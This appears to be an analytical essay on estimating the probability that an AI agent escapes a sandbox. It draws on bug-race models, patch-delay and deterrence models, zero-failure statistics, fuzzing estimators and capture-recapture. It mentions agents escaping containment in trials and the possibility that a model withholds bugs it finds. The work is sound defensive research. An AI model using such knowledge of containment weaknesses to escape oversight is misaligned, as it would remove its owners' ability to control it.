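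These are impressions rather than measurements, but people asking similar models similar questions would plausibly get similar answers. If attackers use those models too, the first row of the overlap table becomes more realistic, and defenders who search first remove more of the bugs that attackers would have found. High overlap also means that an attacker may already have a bug that defenders have just found.

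People working separately can also find the same bug. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports two such collisions on the final day of the hacking contest, held in May 2026. One entry against Red Hat Linux used a bug that was already known, and an attack on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code overlapped with an earlier attempt. The organizers had paid for 39 unique zero-days in the first two days, so most entries evidently didn't collide.

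### When fixes arrive late

Finding a bug doesn't protect a sandbox until someone writes a fix and the owner installs it. Suppose the owner of the example sandbox has missed a tenth of the fixes from the defenders' 100 units of searching. The missing fixes are mostly for easy bugs, so the chance of escape for an attacker with 100 units rises from 13% to 30%. In the Trail of Bits trial, an agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached the researcher's version of Linux.

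A fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the bug was. Bagnall argued that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. The exploit developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in the PaperCut printing software, in which the attackers used hundreds of AI agents and broke into their first real target in under four hours. These figures describe different tasks, but an owner who takes weeks to install fixes now takes a much bigger risk than before.

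Published in June 2026, Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes continuously updated software as a pool of bugs that refills:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here U is the number of undiscovered bugs, η is the rate at which updates add new ones, and d is the rate at which people find them. The last term, χ, covers bugs that disappear before anyone finds them, for example because developers delete old code. The discovery rate d is proportional to U, so a tool that searches k times as fast finds k times as many bugs at first. Those bugs join a repair queue, and the backlog stays under control only if, in the long run, they arrive more slowly than the repair team can fix them.

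Suppose updates add five bugs a month and people find 5% of the undiscovered bugs each month. The number of undiscovered bugs settles at 100, and people find five a month. The team can fix ten a month, so it keeps up. Then a new tool makes searching ten times as fast. At first, people find 50 bugs a month, and after about four months the backlog of found but unfixed bugs reaches roughly 60. As fewer undiscovered bugs remain, finds fall back toward five a month. After about a year and a half, the backlog is nearly gone and only about ten undiscovered bugs remain.

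The total number of unfixed bugs falls throughout this period, so the faster tool helps the defenders if nobody else has it. An attacker with the same tool could find most of the 60 bugs in the backlog before the defenders fix them. If updates added 12 bugs a month instead of five, the backlog would keep growing, with or without the new tool.

Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through networks of 260 connected systems, using invented numbers. When search was eight times as fast, doubling the repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weakening the connections by 60%. Combining the two was slightly better, at 0.62. Faster repair therefore did better than isolation in this case, although the paper's abstract says that isolating systems from each other can reduce the damage more than faster repair does.

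Cosandal and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, are interested in how many attackers gather around a bug before someone patches it. They use a branching process, in which each attacker attracts others at random. Each attacker exploits the bug once and then leaves. Let g be the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they leave. New bugs appear at rate γ, defenders find each one at rate δ, and the repair team can patch bugs at rate μ. The expected number of exploits per bug is finite only if

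g < δ and g < μ − γ

The number of attackers grows as exp(gt), while the chance that the bug is still open falls at a rate set by the slower of the two defensive steps. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance falls, a few bugs that stay open for a very long time make the average infinite. For a fixed sum of δ and μ, defenders do best when δ equals μ − γ, and extra effort on the faster step helps little.

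In the main example, a bug attracts 34 exploits on average. When the capabilities of both attackers and defenders double, the average becomes infinite. Patching is then easily fast enough, but attackers gather faster than defenders can find the bugs.

That result assumes that attackers attract others twice as fast but take as long as before to carry out an exploit and leave, which raises g from 0.15 to 0.55. If attackers also finish twice as fast, the same formula gives about seven exploits per bug, fewer than the original 34. An infinite average also requires an endless supply of attackers. In a second version of the model, where interest in a bug fades over time, the average is always finite.

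How many attackers succeed matters less for a sandbox, where one success may be enough. The paper also gives a formula for the chance that at least one attacker finds a bug before someone patches it. In the main example, doubling both sides' capabilities sharply increases the number of exploits but lowers that chance from 87% to 77%, because the patching queue moves much faster.

### When attackers weigh the cost

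In both of these models, attackers keep arriving whatever the defenders do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) lets the attacker respond to the defender. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. Here the defender first decides how much to spend on finding bugs and on repairing the damage from attacks, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

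Suppose the attacker uses effort E and finds a bug at rate s per unit of effort, while the defender finds and fixes it at rate m. The chance that the attacker gets there first is

sE/(sE + m)

The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the break-in lasts and pays c per unit of effort. The defender ends break-ins at rate μ. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all if

m × μ ≥ v × s/c

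Faster repair can therefore deter an attack by making success less valuable. In the paper's baseline example, with v = 4 and every other parameter equal to 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the attacker becomes 100 times as good at searching, its chance of success rises to 95%. To bring it back to 50%, the defender has to increase m × μ by a factor of 100, for example by both finding bugs and ending break-ins ten times as fast. The defender may decide that this costs more than the break-ins would.

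These results apply better to a criminal who rents computers by the hour than to an AI agent in a sandbox. An agent that uses its owner's computing power may pay almost nothing to search, so nothing in the model would deter it. Ending the break-in quickly helps only if the damage can be undone. If the agent copies itself or sends out secrets in the first minute, repairing the sandbox an hour later doesn't reverse that.

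Majumdar and Chavan also prove that defenders can eventually cover every attack in a finite set. They assume that in each round of testing, every remaining attack has at least a probability ε of discovery, and that repairs work and last. With N attacks, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

N × (1 − ε)^t

For 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, about 990 rounds give defenders a 95% chance of covering them all. If the hardest attack has a one-in-a-million chance of discovery per round, reaching the same 95% chance takes about ten million rounds. If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders may eventually cover each one but never have all of them covered at once. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the same reasoning applies to a sandbox that gets regular updates.

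### Who gains from cheaper searching?

The head-start formula gives some support to Mozilla's hope that easier bug discovery favors defenders. If searching becomes ten times as effective for everyone, both sides go from 100 units of effort to 1,000. The defenders then leave half as many bugs, and the attacker still finds 19% of those. The chance of escape falls from 13% to 7%, and the limit falls from 53% to 31%.

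Lohn and Jackson's worry about creative tools rested on a practically endless supply of bugs, and under that assumption the defenders' advantage disappears. In the logarithmic model, the expected number of bugs an attacker finds after the defenders have finished is

A × ln((b + D + E)/(b + D))

This hardly changes if both sides search ten times as much, so the disagreement is partly about how quickly the remaining bugs run out. Ten times as much searching by defenders removes half of the remaining bugs when a is 0.3, but only 11% when a is 0.05.

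It also matters who gets a better tool first. If a new AI model can find a kind of bug that nobody could find before, D is zero for that kind, however long people have searched the code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox while access to the model was still restricted. Similarly, someone who plans to confine a new model could first have it examine the sandbox's code, then fix the bugs it finds, but this works only if the model reports everything it discovers.

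*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, May 2026) argues that the main obstacle for defenders has shifted from finding bugs to dealing with them. It splits the cost of a search into five parts: generating possible bugs, checking them, showing what an attacker could do with them, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing the fixes. AI has made the first part very cheap. In one campaign with Mythos Preview, 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen bugs, or roughly $400 to $800 per bug.

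Checking the reports can easily cost as much. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports for its 22 confirmed Firefox vulnerabilities, or about five to check for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability if an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each report. The hours are their assumption, and better tools could reduce them. Defenders also have advantages that outsiders lack, such as complete test suites, knowledge of how people use the software, and the authority to release a fix.

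The severity of this bottleneck depends on who maintains the code. Mozilla fixed hundreds of security bugs in one month, which suggests that a well-staffed project can keep up with a sudden increase in reports. But many open-source projects rely on volunteers who check reports in their spare time. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that companies that depend on such projects pay for the searching and checking, and send maintainers tested fixes instead of raw reports.

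There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the backlog unusually often. CyberScoop reports that the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. But the count covers only disclosed bugs, so it excludes any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

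A sandbox's owner usually depends on several teams to fix bugs. The hypervisor's developers may fix a bug in a day, while a fix for the host's kernel has to pass through the kernel's developers, the company that packages Linux and the owner's update schedule. An attacker can use any known flaw that hasn't been fixed, so the slowest team's delay may matter more than how fast the others find and fix bugs.

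## Can the escape probability of a real sandbox be estimated?

An owner who has fixed every known bug still doesn't know how many usable ones remain, and the formulas for the escape curve need that number. The owner can only test the sandbox and draw conclusions from the results. Statisticians have several methods for this, many from medicine and wildlife biology. These methods can give reasonable answers about an attacker similar to the tester, but they provide very little information about a stronger one.

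### When no test has led to an escape

Suppose an owner runs an AI agent n times, each time in a fresh copy of the sandbox, and it never escapes. If the true chance of escape per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−pn). That is below 5% whenever pn is above 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about

3/n

If 300 trials produce no escape, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape probability at about 3/300, or 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients.

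The best estimate of p differs from the bound and depends on what the owner believed before the trials. If the owner first treated every value of p as equally likely, the posterior mean after 300 clean trials is 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

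*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that owners can also be too cautious when they combine bounds. If ten different sandboxes each have no escapes in 300 trials, each has a 95% upper bound of about 1%, and adding these bounds gives 10% for the sum of the ten escape probabilities, s. But the chance of no escapes in all 3,000 trials is about exp(−300s), so the 95% upper bound on s is only 1%.

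A more serious problem is that the trials may not be independent. If a setup mistake stops the agent's tools from working, all 300 trials will fail for a reason unrelated to the sandbox. The bound also applies only to the budget used in the trials. As Marchand and colleagues warned, a sandbox that no agent has escaped on a small budget may still have a usable vulnerability.

### How much can testing show?

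Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that a critical aircraft system fails less than once per billion hours. If a program has already run for t0 hours without failing, they put the chance that it will run for another t hours at

((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

This has the same form as the head-start formula, but here a and b describe what the observer believed about the failure rate before the test. For an observer with no prior information, the formula becomes t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

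The same reasoning applies to a sandbox. Suppose an agent fails to escape in 300 trials of ten hours each, and the owner then runs 1,000 copies of it for a year. If all of them try to escape the whole time, they will spend about 8.8 million hours on it. An observer who relied only on the 3,000 hours of testing would estimate a 0.03% chance that the sandbox holds.

That figure is so low because the observer considers only the tests. An owner may have other good evidence, such as a small trusted base or a proof. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that most of the owner's confidence would have to come from this other evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to show that a program will typically run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

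A good record with similar products is only modest evidence that a new sandbox is secure. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten secure sandboxes in a row would give the eleventh a 92% chance of being secure. In practice, the owner wouldn't know that the first ten were secure, only that nobody had reported an escape.

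In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but longer tests made it more important to know whether the test equipment worked and would detect a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

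### Counting what tests have seen only once

A test that doesn't break anything can still show how much of a program's behavior remains unexplored. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each test input is like a caught insect, and each path through the program's code is like a species. If the surveyors have caught many species only once, there are probably many more that they haven't caught at all.

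The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. The chance that the next test reveals something new is about

f1/n

where f1 is the number of behaviors that have appeared exactly once in n tests. If 20 behaviors have appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, there is about a 2% chance that the next test will show a new one.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. The table gives the estimates for the first day.

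| Time | Inputs tested | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The fuzzer never crashed the library, so a crash would be new behavior. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the chance that it reveals any new behavior. But an attacker tries many inputs. At the estimated rate, another 124.8 million inputs could reveal up to about 95 new paths, and one of them might lead to a crash.

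If the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would give a much tighter upper bound on the chance of a crash, about 2 in 100 million per input. The main advantage of counting rare behaviors is that it also gives an estimate of how many remain unseen:

f1²/(2 × f2)

where f2 is the number of behaviors seen exactly twice. After a day, f2 was 42, so the formula gives about 107 unseen paths. Over the rest of the week, the fuzzer found roughly 300.

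AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the search, but the simple formulas assume it stays constant. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators for fuzzers that don't adapt in this way substantially underestimate the risk when used with fuzzers that do. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to search for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

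The estimate can also be much too high. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth test reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good-Turing formula counts each piece separately, so the estimated "probability" jumps from 0.04 to 10.2. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached code no other test reached. Three of the 100 tests did, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.03.

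In trials on eight programs with a fuzzer that doesn't learn, this method typically had about a fifth of the error of the Good-Turing estimate. Estimates were much less accurate for fuzzers that learn. One existing estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and a version of the new method was too high by a factor of about 30. An AI agent that reads code and changes its plan learns far more during a search than AFL does, so there is little reason to expect these formulas to work better for it.

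Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a fuzzer that a company used to help certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how long to run it or how much risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme thinks statistical estimates would be an improvement, but only for attackers whose resources and fuzzers are no better than the tester's. The estimates also cover only bugs that the test can trigger and detect, so a fuzzer that checks for memory errors might trigger a sandbox escape without detecting it.

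### Estimating the pool from the overlap between searches

Biologists often estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second group. This method, called capture-recapture, also works in principle for bugs. If two independent searches find n1 and n2 bugs, with m in common, the estimated total is

n1 × n2/m

Suppose one team finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 12 bugs are found by both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 bugs, or 30%. If its 30 bugs are also 30% of all the bugs, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain.

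Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target, and knew of nobody who had tried capture-recapture techniques on zero-days. The method assumes that every bug is equally likely to be found, but Geer notes that bugs vary from trivial to nearly impossible to find. This variation can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, which each team finds 80% of the time, and 950 hard ones, which each team finds 1% of the time. Each team finds about 50 bugs, and any two teams have about 32 in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 76 bugs instead of 1,000.

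One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each level of difficulty. Geer cites simulations by Vander Wiel and Votta, who recommend this as long as more than one person finds some of the bugs at each level. In the example, the teams would have only about a 9% chance of finding any hard bug in common, so the remedy would usually fail for the hard bugs, where the owner needs it most.

The teams' searches may not be independent, either. Teams that use the same AI model may find the same bugs, which makes the pool look smaller than it is. Teams that deliberately examine different parts of the code will have few bugs in common, which makes the pool look larger than it is. In a study of OpenBSD, Ozment combined discoveries that clearly depended on one another into single events, because models of vulnerability discovery often assume independence without checking it.

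Spring thinks capture-recapture doesn't work for fuzzing at all, partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same bug. If three of the 12 matches in the first example were pairs of different bugs, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 133. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that the method can produce extreme overestimates and underestimates even when people inspect software by hand.

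Geer also describes a version in which the searchers remove the bugs they find. If two equally thorough searches find n1 and then n2 bugs, the original total was about n1²/(n1 − n2). Finding 50 and then 40 implies about 250. The formula doesn't apply to Mozilla's two AI searches of Firefox, because the second was much more powerful than the first. They led to 22 and then 271 security fixes, for which the formula gives a negative number of bugs.

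A well-tested sandbox may have no known escapes to count. Its owner can still estimate the number of lesser bugs, but then has to guess what share of them would let a program escape.

### Bugs that the tester cannot find

All of these methods describe what a particular searcher would find by continuing to search. A bug that the searcher can't find has a discovery rate of zero, so the test results would be equally likely whether the sandbox had no such bugs or a hundred.

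Suppose an owner thinks there is a 30% chance that a sandbox has a bug the test agent could find and, independently, a 20% chance that it has a bug that only a more capable attacker could find. The chance that it has at least one of these bugs is 44%. The owner then runs a test that would detect the first kind of bug 99% of the time, and the test finds nothing. The chance that the first kind of bug exists falls from 30% to 0.4%, but the chance that the sandbox has at least one bug of either kind falls only to 20.3%. No number of further tests with the same agent could bring it below 20%.

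Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* limits its estimates to known types of bug, because nobody can count the bugs that make an attack possible before someone has thought of the attack. It gives the historical example of cross-site request forgery, in which one website tricks a visitor's browser into sending commands to another.

To extend a test result to a stronger attacker, an owner must assume something about how that attacker differs from the tester. The simplest assumption is that the attacker can find only the bugs the tester could find, but finds them faster, each at a constant rate. If three hundred ten-hour trials produce no escapes, the tester's total discovery rate is at most about one escape per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the escape probability for one ten-hour attack.

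| Attacker's speed compared with the test agent | Upper bound on escape probability |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.0% |
| 10 times as fast | 9.5% |
| 100 times as fast | 63% |
| 1,000 times as fast | over 99.9% |

These are upper bounds, and the true probabilities may be far lower. But 300 trials without an escape would do little to reassure an owner who expects an attacker 100 times as fast. If the attacker also has more reach, the trials don't support any bound below 100%.

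### What bounties and exploit prices measure

Prizes for sandbox escapes offer indirect evidence of how much effort an escape takes. If someone wins one, the work probably cost less than they expected to gain from it. If a large prize goes unclaimed for a long time, finding an escape may cost more than the prize is worth.

At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE escaped the sandbox in Microsoft's Edge browser with a chain of four bugs, according to the Zero Day Initiative (2026), which runs the contest. Security Point Break (2026) puts the prize at $175,000, which would pay for 1,750 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. But the escape could have taken much less time, because the organizers set the prizes. Winning also brings publicity, so a team might enter even if the prize didn't cover its costs.

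Failed attempts at the contest are also hard to interpret. One entrant couldn't get an attack on OpenAI's coding tool Codex working in the time allowed, but another used Codex to run code on the host. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that the contest ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years, so the number of winning entries may understate how many working attacks people had.

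Bounties for a single sandbox have similar limits. If nobody had found a serious flaw in Vercel's challenge, that would have been some evidence that one was hard to find in two weeks for $50,000, but weak evidence about an attacker who had a year to search or could sell the flaw elsewhere for more. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the discovery rate unless someone records how many hours people searched, including those who found nothing.

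The effort needed to find a bug also depends on how well people search. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, used records of 968 vulnerabilities to simulate different ways of assigning extra fuzzing sessions to open-source projects. With the same vulnerabilities to find, a strategy that used predictions of when new ones were likely to appear needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no such predictions.

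AI can reduce the cost much further, which makes old prices unreliable. In the Trail of Bits trial, an agent escaped from a QEMU virtual machine in about 12 hours. Suppose $100,000 once bought enough search for a 1% chance of escape. If the same search becomes 100 times cheaper and discovery rates stay constant, $100,000 buys a 63% chance. A price from two years ago may reflect what experts charged then more than how safe the sandbox is now.

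### Escapes that need no software bug

An estimate based on bug searches can miss mistakes in how people set up the sandbox. The Stack reports that Vercel's challenge followed sandbox failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Vercel wrote that recent research and incidents had shown that an agent needs only one overlooked network path to escape containment.

Such a path may use only software that works as its developers intended. For example, an owner might let an agent download software packages from an approved server without realizing that the server also forwards requests to other sites. The agent could then contact a system that the owner meant to block, and searching the hypervisor for bugs would never reveal this path.

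Setup mistakes can easily account for most of the total risk. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker escapes through a bug and, independently, a 5% chance that the setup leaves another way out, the total is about 6%. Removing every bug would reduce the total only to 5%.

Owners can estimate this part of the risk by inspecting real installations. If they check 300 randomly chosen ones and find no unintended connections, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of installations that have one. But the bound covers only connections that the inspectors know how to recognize, and someone may change the settings after the inspection.

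### What to report

An estimate is useful only if readers can tell which attacker and sandbox it describes. The table shows what an owner could report after the 300 trials in the earlier example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A named AI model with specified tools and its safeguards off |
| Budget | 300 separate attempts of up to ten hours each |
| Sandbox | Exact versions and settings of the hypervisor, host kernel and network filter |
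| Result | No escapes |
| Upper bound | 1% per attempt for this attacker and budget, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The attempts were independent, the test would have detected an escape, and the real sandbox has the same setup as the test copies |

The report should also list changes that would make the estimate out of date, such as a software update, a new network connection or a better model. Any figure for a stronger attacker should be on a separate line, with the assumed gain in speed and the owner's estimate of the chance that the sandbox has a bug the test agent couldn't find. If the owner has no good grounds for that estimate, the upper bound on a stronger attacker's escape probability should be 100%.
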